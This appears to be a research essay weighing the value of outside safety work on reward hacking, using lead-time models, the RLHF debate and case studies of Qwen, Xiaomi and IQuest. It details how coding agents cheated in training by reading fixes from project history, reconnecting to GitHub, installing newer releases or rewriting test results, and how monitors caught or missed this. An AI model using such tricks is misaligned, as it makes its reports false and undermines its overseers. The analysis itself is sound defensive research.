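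In 2026, companies increased their monitoring after the Hugging Face incident. This supports the part of the argument that says effort rises after a shock, but it isn't evidence that effort falls when no new incidents occur. Companies that have hired monitoring staff and written new rules may keep them for years, since organisations often find it harder to end a programme than to start one.

Small warnings also had much less effect than large ones. OpenAI, for example, resumed testing after its agents had caused an outage. If companies ignore minor failures anyway, fixing them does little to reduce attention to safety. Major incidents do get attention, but they harm people who never consented, and governments might not respond well.

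The same level of effort may also leave more failures as models become more capable, and each failure may do more damage. Outside work could then stop safety from falling further behind, even if it never permanently reduced incidents. After a fix, people take time to become less careful, and users are protected in the meantime.

Finally, a lot of outside work makes failures easier to see, as the measurements by METR, AISI and Transluce did. In the thermostat model, such work should increase concern, because people react to the failures they know about. The greatest danger is a fix that hides a model's cheating but leaves the model just as likely to cheat, since companies then relax even though the risk is unchanged. Researchers therefore have a good reason to publish the rate of cheating along with the fix, including any cases the fix failed to prevent.

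Anyone persuaded by the argument might fund policy advocacy or research on verifying treaties instead. Technology companies may respond to that too, by spending more on lobbying when their critics do. A supporter of advocacy could reply that the lobbying at least costs the companies money, and that the public tends to distrust them. But advocates also have to estimate how much of their effort the companies will cancel out.

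### Bringing deployment forward

*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* gives a different reason to expect harm. Wei Dai argues that if leaders are holding an AI back because of a problem they can see, fixing it removes a reason to wait. The AI then comes out sooner, and researchers have less time to solve the problems leaders have overlooked.

For example, a company might refuse to release a model because the model keeps tampering with tests. The company's own fix would be ready in June. Meanwhile, researchers will solve a hidden failure that the company doesn't know about in May. If the company waits for its own fix, it releases the model in June with both problems solved. If an outside team supplies a fix for the tampering in March, the company releases the model then, with the hidden failure still unsolved.

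Wei Dai therefore thinks work on highly legible problems has low or even negative expected value, and compares it to work on capabilities. Making an illegible problem legible would be almost as good as solving it, because leaders would then wait for a solution. By the same reasoning, a project can become harmful halfway through. Wei Dai thinks researchers who have convinced leaders that a problem is real should consider moving to one that leaders still overlook.

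Several commenters on the post doubted that leaders would wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" incident involving the company's chatbot, Grok. Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems. Wei Dai replied that the argument still works if it is about problems "actually likely to gate deployment" rather than legible problems.

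That change makes the argument much less relevant to ordinary reward hacking. Companies already release models that cheat, as METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol show, so a fix for cheating won't remove much of a barrier to release.

The argument is stronger where a failure does stop a company from training or releasing a model. A good outside tool might have shortened OpenAI's pauses in training after the Hugging Face incident, or Anthropic's freeze on changes to its environments. But it would probably have brought the next models forward by weeks at most, and the benefit of better monitoring might have outweighed that harm. The harm would be greater if future pauses lasted a year.

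A different objection, raised by one commenter, is that researchers should be suspicious of any argument that they shouldn't do something plainly useful because other people might react badly. Wei Dai answered that the case against capabilities research has the same form, because a more capable AI does harm only if somebody deploys it carelessly. The commenter thought the two cases differed because capabilities researchers directly build the dangerous thing. The difference is one of degree, but it matters because a researcher who fixes timer tampering can be fairly confident that the fix will protect users, and much less confident that it will change a release date.

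Legibility also comes in degrees, as Wei Dai acknowledges. A company's engineers may understand a problem its chief executive has never heard of, and a problem that worries one company may not worry another. Working on a half-understood problem is often the best way to make it clearer, because a researcher who tries to fix it learns how often it occurs and why simple remedies fail. Reward hacking seems to be half-understood, since leaders know about the general problem but not about every hack. An outside team that looks for new hacks therefore does some of the work Wei Dai recommends.

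Some hidden problems may also be impossible to solve until researchers have dealt with more obvious ones. For example, researchers may need the skills they gain from aligning current models before they can align systems that are more capable than people. Wei Dai attributes a version of this argument to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and responds that there may be even less obvious problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on. Other critics of visible fixes worry that these fixes can make the hidden problems worse.

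### When more safety work means more risk

Risk compensation is the idea that people respond to better safety by taking more risks. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. *Notes on risk compensation* applies the idea to AI with a simple model in which the developer only decides how capable a system to deploy. The model differs from the budget argument because the developer does no safety work of its own that outside work could displace.

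Let S be the amount of safety work and C the capability of the system. The model sets the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at e^(−C/S), which falls as capability rises and increases with more safety work. If there is no catastrophe, the developer gets a benefit of C + k, where k is the value of life without the AI compared with a catastrophe. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise:

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

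When S is greater than k, the developer's best choice is C = S − k. The probability of avoiding a catastrophe is then e^(−(1 − k/S)). If k is positive, meaning that the developer would rather live without the AI than suffer the catastrophe, this probability falls as S increases. Each improvement in safety leads the developer to deploy a system so much more capable that the overall risk goes up.

This continues only while the developer has more capability to gain. The table shows what happens, in arbitrary units, when k is 1 and the most capable system worth deploying has a C of 3.

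| Safety work (S) | Capability the developer chooses (C) | Chance of avoiding a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 8 | 3 | 69% |
| 30 | 3 | 90% |

With very little safety work, the developer deploys nothing and there is no risk. More safety work raises the risk by making deployment attractive, but once the developer has reached its limit, further work makes the system safer. Aircraft followed a similar path. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, almost nobody would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Once people were flying regularly, further safety work made each flight much safer.

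So the effect depends on how much safety concerns are holding developers back. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* argues that developers show little "meaningful restraint", in which case safety work would not lead them to take much more risk and would help in the ordinary way. The post's author largely agreed about the systems of the time, but thought developers could well become more restrained as AI became more powerful and more dangerous. The pauses of 2026 suggest that this has begun to happen, though most were short.

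In practice, efforts to make systems safer usually reduce harm to some extent, partly because users often take time to change their behaviour and benefit from the improvement until they do. But developers can misjudge how much safer a system has become. A fix that removes a tenth of a model's cheating could do net harm if the company believes the fix removed nearly all of it and so gives the model more freedom. Outside researchers can reduce that risk by testing fixes and reporting where they fail.

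### What would make the value exactly zero

Of these arguments, the budget argument most directly implies that outside work on a visible failure is worth nothing. But it concerns the amount of work, and two projects of the same size can have different results. Even if companies cut their own work by a month for every month that outsiders add, the outside work is worth exactly nothing only if the fix arrives on the same date as the company's own would have, reaches the same developers and is equally good, and if the work has no use beyond the visible failure.

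## How much is it worth to have a fix sooner?

The value of a lead time depends on how likely the company is to adopt the outside fix and how much good the fix does in each month gained:

value of lead time = probability of adoption × benefit per month, summed over the months gained

If the benefit changes continuously, the sum becomes an integral. With p for the probability of adoption, L for the lead time in months, and b(t) for the benefit at time t after adoption:

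V = p × ∫ b(t) dt, from t = 0 to t = L

The lead starts when the company begins to use the fix, which may be well after publication. If engineers needed three months to adapt the published method, a four-month lead would shrink to one. When several developers could use the fix, each has its own probability and lead time, and the total value is the sum across developers.

### Four months' lead, worked through

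In the simplest case, one developer is certain to adopt the fix, and the benefit is the same each month. Having the fix four months sooner is then worth 4 developer-months. If the developer had only a 50% chance of adopting it, the expected value would be 2 developer-months.

But the benefit may grow as models become more capable, because a model that works alone for a day can do more damage by cheating than one that works for ten minutes. One way to put a number on this growth is to use METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. If the benefit of a fix doubles at the same rate, the four months are worth about 1.1, 1.3, 1.6 and 2.0, for a total of 6. The exact sum is:

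(3.6 / ln 2) × (2^(4/3.6) − 1) ≈ 6.0

The unit here is a developer-month at the value it had when the lead began.

The link between time horizon and benefit is an assumption. METR measures the length of tasks that models can complete, which may have little to do with how much harm their cheating causes. Customers may also give models much shorter tasks than the models could manage. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's horizons with OpenAI's and Google's data on how they use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If the harm from cheating depends on the tasks people give models, a doubling time of 3.6 months is probably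 too short.

The benefit could shrink if newer models learn to get around the fix. The table shows the value of a lead under different assumptions, measured in developer-months at their starting value.

| How the monthly benefit changes | Four months' lead | Eight months' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 3.6 months | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| Stays constant | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| Doubles every year | 4.5 | 10.2 |
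| Doubles every 3.6 months | 6.0 | 19.0 |

The choice of assumption changes the answer by a factor of about two for a four-month lead and more than four for an eight-month lead. When the benefit grows quickly, using the average lead time can also understate the value. Suppose a company is equally likely to be eight months behind the outside team or not behind at all. The outside team's average lead is four months, which would be worth 6 developer-months if the benefit doubled every 3.6 months. But an eight-month lead would be worth 19 developer-months and no lead would be worth nothing, so the expected value is 9.5.

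### When a short lead lasts and when it disappears

The formula stops counting when the company's own fix would have arrived. Some effects continue after that.

Having a fix sooner is valuable partly because companies use existing models to build new ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI companies have for years used models for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. If a model cheats by writing a filter that passes its tests but lets bad data through, the next model may learn from that data. A timely fix protects both models. A company that discovers the fault later can go back to an earlier copy, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, but it loses the training done since that copy was saved.

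This also makes the exact date important. Suppose a company begins a training run in January and sells the resulting model from April to December. An outside fix ready in December goes into the run, while the company's own fix, ready in February, would have come too late. Having the fix two months sooner then gives customers a better model for nine months. The advantage is much smaller if the company can add the fix partway through training or in a later update.

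A short lead can also last when one piece of research has to follow another. Suppose a test for hidden cheating takes a year to develop, and researchers can't begin until they have a scorer that models can't tamper with. If the scorer arrives four months early, so do the test and any work that depends on it. This works only if nothing else is delaying the test. If the test also needs a more capable model that won't exist for another year, having the scorer four months early makes no difference.

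A lead is also worth nothing if nobody needs the fix yet. For example, if a company never ran agents together, it would hardly have mattered whether a defence against agents that take orders from one another arrived in 2023 or 2024. An early fix becomes valuable only if the company needs it before it could develop its own. That need can arise suddenly, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

Some safety methods may not work on the models that outside researchers can afford to train. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) raises the possibility that much progress in AI depends on algorithms that become useful only at a larger scale, though he notes that METR foresees no such bottleneck. If the same is true of some safety methods, an outside group could spend a year on a method that fails on small models, while a company with a larger model gets it working in a few weeks.

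Finally, AI may soon make the same research much cheaper. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR concluded in November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. METR thought that AI doing research probably explained most of the change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, which makes the evidence hard to check from outside.

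If AI speeds up safety research, outside teams' lead over companies will shrink. Suppose an outside team needs 4 months to develop a fix and the company would need 12, so the lead is 8 months. If AI makes both twice as fast, they need 2 and 6 months, and the lead falls to 4. If only the company speeds up, perhaps because it has a stronger unreleased model, the lead falls to 2. A funder choosing between similar projects should therefore give some preference to those that can finish soon.

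### Training from human feedback, 2017 to 2023

The best-documented dispute about lead time concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people several answers from a model and ask which they prefer. A second model learns to predict those preferences, and developers then train the first model by reinforcement learning, using the predictions as its score. Safety researchers developed much of this method. Ever since it helped make chatbots a commercial success, they have argued about whether it was good for safety.

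In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) describes his own part in developing RLHF. He first wrote about the approach in 2015 and joined OpenAI full-time in 2017. He considered starting with simulated feedback, but Amodei, then his manager, persuaded him that real human feedback would be more convincing. The first project was surprisingly successful. A prototype with language models in mid-2017 was less promising, and he did not scale it up. Geoffrey Irving, who also joined OpenAI in 2017, started a larger team in 2018 that finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019.

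Christiano later took over the team and refined the method until it seemed ready for products. Some of his colleagues then began putting it into OpenAI's products, and he left at the start of 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

Christiano concedes that RLHF was "definitely going to be done sooner or later". He still thinks it was valuable to do it earlier, partly because basic fixes prepare the way for harder research. He also thinks that without RLHF, developers might have settled for cruder methods that gave them less control over what they were rewarding.

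Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, believed the work had sped up AI much more than Christiano thought. He saw RLHF as almost the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3, and believed ChatGPT had set off an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He estimated the effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities and attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF.

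Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and could hold a conversation, at a time when most people had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought that training on well-written example dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have caught up anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also objected that if every important event received as much credit as Habryka gave ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the actual changes in investment.

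They then tried to quantify the disagreement. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought it could vary by about half from year to year, and that about half of that variation depended on which products succeeded. The success of products could therefore account for $50 billion to $125 billion, and $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that. Once Christiano understood how broadly Habryka was defining investment, he said he would probably agree that ChatGPT had raised the total by 2% to 5%.

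They still disagreed about how much sooner powerful AI would arrive as a result. Christiano estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected the extra money to go more directly towards powerful AI and thought each dollar might therefore count three to five times as much. He also gave some weight to the chance that ChatGPT had made competition much fiercer. Multiplying Christiano's range by three to five gives 3 to 20 weeks, which contains all of Habryka's range, so their disagreement about how much each dollar counts could account for most of the gap.

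Both estimates are for the release of ChatGPT, which involved many decisions besides the early research on RLHF. Christiano's estimate for his own work is much smaller. In a footnote he added later, he guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, which may have brought powerful AI forward by "a few days". The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

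Even if RLHF deserves half the credit for ChatGPT, the early researchers would be responsible for half of the 8 to 16 weeks only if OpenAI would otherwise have had no RLHF by November 2022. If another team there would have developed it six months later, the release might have been a little later or a little worse.

Habryka doubted that anyone else was close, pointing out that no other company focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system. Anthropic had one, but many of its staff came from the same group at OpenAI. Christiano answered that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, specialised in RL and would have done the same or something equally good. Habryka did not count that as independent evidence either. He thought Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued strongly that it would speed up commercial AI.

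The evidence is also inconclusive on whether other methods would have worked as well as RLHF. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI had released two similar models, one trained on highly rated answers and a later one trained with RLHF. Christiano saw only a modest difference in quality between them. In February 2023, Microsoft released a chatbot called Sydney, which behaved so badly that Habryka called it "economically unviable". He took this as a sign that RLHF was commercially important, since Microsoft had apparently not used it. But that was a guess about Microsoft's methods, and others thought the company had trained Sydney poorly. For example, Sydney repeated itself a lot, while some earlier models without RLHF did not.

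Christiano concedes that most of the methods he hoped would follow RLHF did not work well on GPT-3 and seem to have started working only on later models. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge, to give interesting results on fairly small models, but they needed models roughly a hundred times larger than he had thought. So the researchers "could have just waited" until other people developed RLHF, and spent the time on approaches that work at smaller scale. Christiano calls this the most compelling argument he knows against the value of the RLHF work.

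The concession weakens the case for RLHF as preparation for later research. But the early work may still have given researchers useful experience, and OpenAI had a cleaner method when it needed one.

The dispute also shows that getting a safety technique sooner can mean getting more capable models sooner. RLHF made models follow instructions better, which reduced some kinds of bad behaviour and made the models easier to sell. If RLHF would have arrived anyway, the early work is responsible for the protection it provided, and for the harm from the investment that followed, only to the extent that it made them happen sooner or differently. Neither critics nor defenders of the early researchers can discount one as inevitable and count the other in full.

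Christiano gives two more reasons to think the harm was smaller. If developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly when they found out, so later progress would have made up some of the delay. He also thinks a week mattered less in 2018, when few people were working to reduce the risks of AI. By the same reasoning, speeding up AI by a week today could do more harm, because far more people are now using that time to prepare.

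### What a six-week delay is worth

Recent estimates suggest that delays at AI companies can have very different effects on when dangerous AI arrives. In November 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had postponed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks. StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) quotes a passage in which he calls this "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

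The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks the effect on danger is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the median delay to dangerous capabilities in the group's model is only 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of the six weeks, though the group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The delay is this short because Anthropic's other research continues while pretraining waits, so the company can make up most of the lost time.

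Amodei also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger new model to help build the next one. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Although 14 days is shorter than six weeks, the group expects the wait to have a larger effect because it applies to one new model after another and slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. The estimates below are medians with wide uncertainty, and those for waiting periods assume that companies keep them in place for years if necessary.

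| What the company delays | Length of delay | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of one model | Six weeks | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| Use of each new model for AI research | 14 days | Full automation of AI research arrives about 2 weeks later, and of nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| Use of each new model for AI research | 60 to 90 days | The same two milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

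Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to study a later milestone, superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The word "only" in their title shows that they think even 126 days is too little. During each wait, researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

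These figures matter for safety research because an outside tool might let a company shorten a pause. If shortening a pause speeds up progress as much as lengthening it slows progress down, a tool that cut six weeks from a company's delay before pretraining would bring dangerous capabilities forward by 2 or 3 days. A tool that let a company skip the waiting period before using each new model could do much more harm. The harm from an early fix therefore depends more on which activity it lets the company resume than on how many weeks it saves.

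This also puts a rough limit on the argument about bringing deployment forward. Suppose better monitoring had allowed OpenAI to resume RL one week earlier after the Hugging Face incident. If a pause in RL has the same proportional effect as a pause in pretraining, dangerous capabilities would have arrived about ten hours sooner. The effect could be several times larger, since RL has driven much of the recent progress, but still only a day or two.

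### How to estimate a lead time

All these calculations need an estimate of when the company would have found the fix without help. Researchers can't observe that date, but they can look at cases where two groups made the same discovery independently.

*Idea twins* (Bikard, 2020) describes an automated way to find such cases in scientific papers. If later papers often cite the same two papers side by side, the two probably report the same discovery. Bikard is interested in how the environment shapes what becomes of an idea, much as studies of human twins show how different environments affect people with the same genes. A researcher could also use the pairs to estimate lead times, by finding those in which one paper came from an AI company and the other from outside, and measuring the time between the two.

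That gap would probably underestimate lead time. When one group publishes, another that is a year behind will often read the paper and stop. The second discovery never appears, so the remaining pairs are mostly close races. Bikard's method also misses papers with few citations. New Things Under the Sun's *How common is independent discovery?* reports that the method found 10,927 pairs among more than 29 million papers in a medical database, but many of the other papers could never have qualified.

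Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, avoid part of this problem. Structural biologists work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, and journals require them to put their results in a shared database before publication. The results usually stay hidden for two to six months. If a second team deposits the same structure during that period, it must have finished the work without seeing the first team's results. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races from 1999 to 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or about 5%.

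AI companies could create similar evidence. A company could keep a sealed, dated description of each safety method it develops, and open it when an outsider publishes something similar. If the company had already finished its method, the outside work didn't give it a fix any sooner. If it had only begun, its notes would help show how much work remained. An outside evaluator with access to the company's records could check the dates, and the company might be willing to publish the length of the gap even if it kept the method secret.

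Such records would be especially useful because early work on a problem doesn't always lead to the same solution. New Things Under the Sun describes how the First World War separated scientists on opposing sides. Their research topics drifted apart, rather than both sides making the same discoveries. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians made progress on problems that American mathematicians had struggled with for decades. AI companies share more than wartime enemies did, and their staff move between employers, but secrecy could still lead their research in different directions.

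Evidence from science suggests that independent discovery is less common than famous examples imply. Several studies put the chance of being beaten to a result at 2% to 3% per project. If a project takes a year and the risk stays at that level, the chance that nobody else publishes the idea within 20 years is 54% to 67%. New Things Under the Sun warns that this calculation treats all ideas alike, and that independent discovery is more common for ideas that people already know will be important. Many people will be looking for a fix if a failure is costing several companies money.

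For that reason, a funder shouldn't apply the 2% to 3% rate to reward hacking, since it would imply an average lead of 30 to 50 years. A more plausible guess might be that a company has a 10% chance each month of finding the same fix, which gives an average lead of about ten months. The estimated value depends heavily on the rare cases where the company takes much longer. If the benefit also doubles every 3.6 months, the expected value is infinite whenever the monthly chance of rediscovery is below about 17.5%. Counting only the first two years, a 10% monthly chance gives about 9 developer-months if the benefit is constant and about 80 if it keeps doubling. The second figure is hard to believe, because models and training methods are likely to change enough in two years to make most fixes obsolete.

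The other way to estimate a lead time is to ask the company's staff, who know which projects have people assigned and which are only ideas on a list. It's best to ask before they see the outside result, because afterwards the fix may seem obvious and they may underestimate how long they would have taken to find it. A useful forecast gives a range of dates for a specific fix, such as when most coding environments will have a scorer that models can't edit. Researchers can then check the forecasts against what happened on problems where no outside fix appeared.

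People who work in a field can greatly overestimate the chance that someone else will get there first. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who on average put the chance that a rival would publish first, after they had submitted their own paper, at 27%. The actual figure was about 3%. AI company staff might similarly assume that someone would soon have found a fix that nobody was close to finding.

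Staff can also be too optimistic about their own plans. Christiano intended to finish a language-model version of RLHF in the first half of 2018 and to build a prototype of the next method by the end of that year. By his own account, both schedules were too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. Suppose a company expects to finish a fix in 4 months and an outside team expects to finish its version in 3, for a lead of one month. If the company takes 2.5 times as long as planned, it finishes in 10 months and the lead is 7 months. The outside team may be just as optimistic, in which case its fix would take 7.5 months and the lead would be 2.5 months.

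Racing can also make the results worse. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that in Hill and Stein's data, scientists in the most competitive protein races deposited their results two months faster than those working on less sought-after proteins, but the quality was significantly lower. A safety team hurrying to publish before a company does could also sacrifice quality for speed. If the rushed fix catches only half as much cheating as the better one, having it for four months is worth the same as having the better one for two, and worth less if the company then keeps the rushed fix instead of replacing it.

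## Do published fixes reach smaller and open-weight developers?

A company that fixes reward hacking privately protects only its own models, so outside research can be valuable even if it doesn't help the leading companies get a fix sooner. Suppose a leading company fixes a leak in its training environments in January without publishing the fix, and a university team publishes the same one in March. The leading company gains nothing. But if five smaller developers adopt the published fix in April and would otherwise have taken until October to work it out, each of them gets it six months sooner.

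A smaller developer benefits from a published fix only if it hears about the fix, has the staff and computing power to use it, and cares enough to do so. The amount of work involved depends on what the outside team publishes. If the team publishes only an idea, each developer has to build its own version and test it in its own training. Working code saves most of the building work, though engineers still have to fit it to their own systems. Repaired training environments save even more work, but any flaw left in them spreads to everyone who uses them.

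Some ideas are very easy to copy. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation prompting, in which developers train a model with an instruction that invites it to cheat, then leave the instruction out afterwards. It copied the method from an earlier paper by adding one sentence to the training prompts of two small Qwen models. Both models cheated almost all the time with the sentence and almost never without it. A monitor that reads everything an agent does during a large training run takes far more resources to copy.

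### What Alibaba's Qwen team borrowed and what it built

The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba releases open-weight models and has described its work on reward hacking in some detail. Its *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) covers a coding model that learned partly by fixing old bugs in public software. Each task gives the agent a copy of a project from just before someone fixed the bug. If the copy still contains the project's later history, the agent can look up the fix.

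SWE-bench, a benchmark that began in a university, had this leak, and its maintainers fixed it publicly. Cao and colleagues link to the fix in a footnote and describe removing the same kinds of traces from their own environments. This worked until the agents learned, later in training, to reconnect the project to the code-hosting site GitHub or download a fresh copy. The agents needed internet access to install software and read documentation, so the team blocked only commands that contained both a link to a code repository and a tool for fetching it. After reading the agents' attempts, the team concluded that it had effectively eliminated the cheating.

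Qwen took its first defence from public work and built the second itself. It believed nobody had reported the agents' new trick.

The team also used public data, planting bugs in software projects from five released datasets to make 851,898 training tasks. About 45% of the tasks came from SWE-Flow, which shares several authors with the Qwen report and so hardly counts as outside help. But another 44% came from SWE-rebench, whose authors are not listed among Qwen's contributors. The datasets were not safety projects, but repaired environments could spread in the same way.

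*The Verification Horizon* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), published in June, reports how often the team's models cheated. Agents searched a project's history in 21% of attempts, but by then this no longer helped them, and those attempts passed the tests slightly less often than average. Finding the solution somewhere else still helped a lot. Agents did this in only 4.3% of attempts, but 72% of those passed, compared with 60% overall.

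The team responded with a monitor that checks an agent's commands, files and network use, and penalises suspicious steps during training. An AI reviewer regularly looks for new tricks and adds them to the monitor's list. The table compares a model trained without the monitor to one trained with it, and the last column is the sum of the other two.

| Benchmark | Monitor | Passed without detected cheating | Passed with detected cheating | All passes |
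|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | No | 36.5% | 41.4% | 77.8% |
| | Yes | 65.0% | 0.7% | 65.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | No | 50.7% | 23.8% | 74.5% |
| | Yes | 66.3% | 0.8% | 67.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | No | 33.4% | 20.6% | 54.0% |
| | Yes | 50.3% | 0.1% | 50.4% |
| Average | No | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| | Yes | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The monitored model solved many more bugs honestly, but its overall pass rate was almost eight points lower. A developer that cared only about its published score would have had a reason to leave the monitor out. The improvement may also be smaller than it looks, because the same monitor was used both to train the model and to measure cheating, so any trick it missed counts as an honest pass.

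The two Qwen papers cite very different work. The February report's reference list contains no safety research on reward hacking, and the SWE-bench repair appears only in the footnote. In the other paper, Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by OpenAI researchers for the idea of monitoring an agent's behaviour. They also cite Anthropic's studies of reward hacking and two theoretical papers by researchers outside the leading companies. One, by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, classifies the ways a measure can fail once people optimise for it, and the other, by Joar Skalse and colleagues, defines reward hacking formally. The theory supports the team's argument that no fixed scorer will keep working as models improve, but OpenAI's paper is much closer to the monitor the team built.

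A team can build something first and find the related work later, so a citation doesn't prove that Qwen needed OpenAI's paper. If the idea did come from OpenAI, it reached Qwen within about 15 months, the time between the two papers, and perhaps much sooner, since Qwen may have been using it well before publishing.

### Xiaomi, IQuest and others

The electronics company Xiaomi gives the clearest credit to the SWE-bench repair. According to its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (January 2026), the company installed the corrected benchmark, applied the same repair to the training environments it had built, and then found no reward hacking in repeated checks of its model.

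By October the public repair was no longer enough. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes agents that installed a newer release of the software they were supposed to fix and read the answer there. Xiaomi removed leftover files, restricted network access, and set an AI "hack agent" to look for remaining weaknesses. It found many that the cleanup had missed, so Xiaomi repeated the process until the agent found no more. Confirmed cheating then stayed below 2% in training. The public repair had helped with one leak, but Xiaomi had to do most of the later work itself.

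IQuest was slower to use the repair. According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, a review of the developer's coding model, IQuest first announced a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified. It had not installed the free repair, so it ran the test with outdated files that still let the model see later changes to the software. With the official version, the score was 76.2%. We can't tell from this testing mistake whether the training environments had the same leak.

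IQuest later added safeguards against cheating. In October, *IQuest-Q1* (2026) described cleaned project histories, a system that blocks suspicious commands, and audits that keep confirmed cheating out of the training data. The public correction may have prompted some of these changes, but IQuest could also have found cheating in its own training, as others did. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes early experiments in which models copied answers from project history and leftover build files, and reports removing both. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes similar cleaning and a rule that gives detected cheating no reward.

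These cases suggest that a capable team will often find an obvious leak without help, so a published fix might save it only a few weeks. The fix could save a less careful team much more time, but that team is also less likely to apply it.

Smaller developers both use fixes and contribute them. The AI company Poolside found that all four agent benchmarks it used were open to some form of cheating. According to its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), it repaired the leaks in project history and offered the repairs to the benchmarks' maintainers.

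Public repairs also need upkeep. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) cites a 2026 report of cheating through project history in SWE-bench Pro, a problem people had already discussed in the original SWE-bench. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes a different flaw in SWE-bench that lets an agent add a file that changes the recorded test results to passes. A funder who pays for only one repair may find the same fault in the next benchmark.

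### How capable and widely used open-weight models are

How much these fixes matter depends partly on what open models can do. IQuest compared its model and four other open models with Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On SWE-bench Pro, the open models scored between 57% and 60%, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65% and Opus 5 scored 79%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder test of command-line work, the best open model scored 33%, compared with 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 54% for Opus 5. But on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known security flaws, *IQuest-Q1* reports 84.5% for IQuest's model and 83.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

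IQuest ran some of these tests itself, and two of the open models were "Flash" versions, a name developers usually give to their smaller models. Newer closed models have come out since. The gap in scores varies a lot by task and is hard to convert into months.

A November report by two US House committees suggests that open-weight models trail the frontier in cybersecurity by roughly five months. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer found in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged five months earlier to be too dangerous for general release. The committees concluded that the US could no longer assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity.

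If a new kind of cheating first appears in the leading models, a gap of a few months could give an outside team time to publish a defence before open-weight models can cheat in the same way. But the team would have to work quickly, and smaller developers would have to adopt the defence in much less than 15 months.

Many people now depend on these models without knowing it. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) adds that Airbnb's assistant, which runs on customised Qwen models, handles roughly 80,000 conversations a day with guests and hosts.

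The committees chose these companies as examples to argue against using Chinese models, so their report doesn't give a market share. They also found that much of the use is hard to track, because anyone can download a model, rename it and build it into another product. Wide use also doesn't mean that every fix matters to every user, since a defence against looking up bug fixes does little for someone asking Airbnb about a refund.

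### If leading companies publish the fixes themselves

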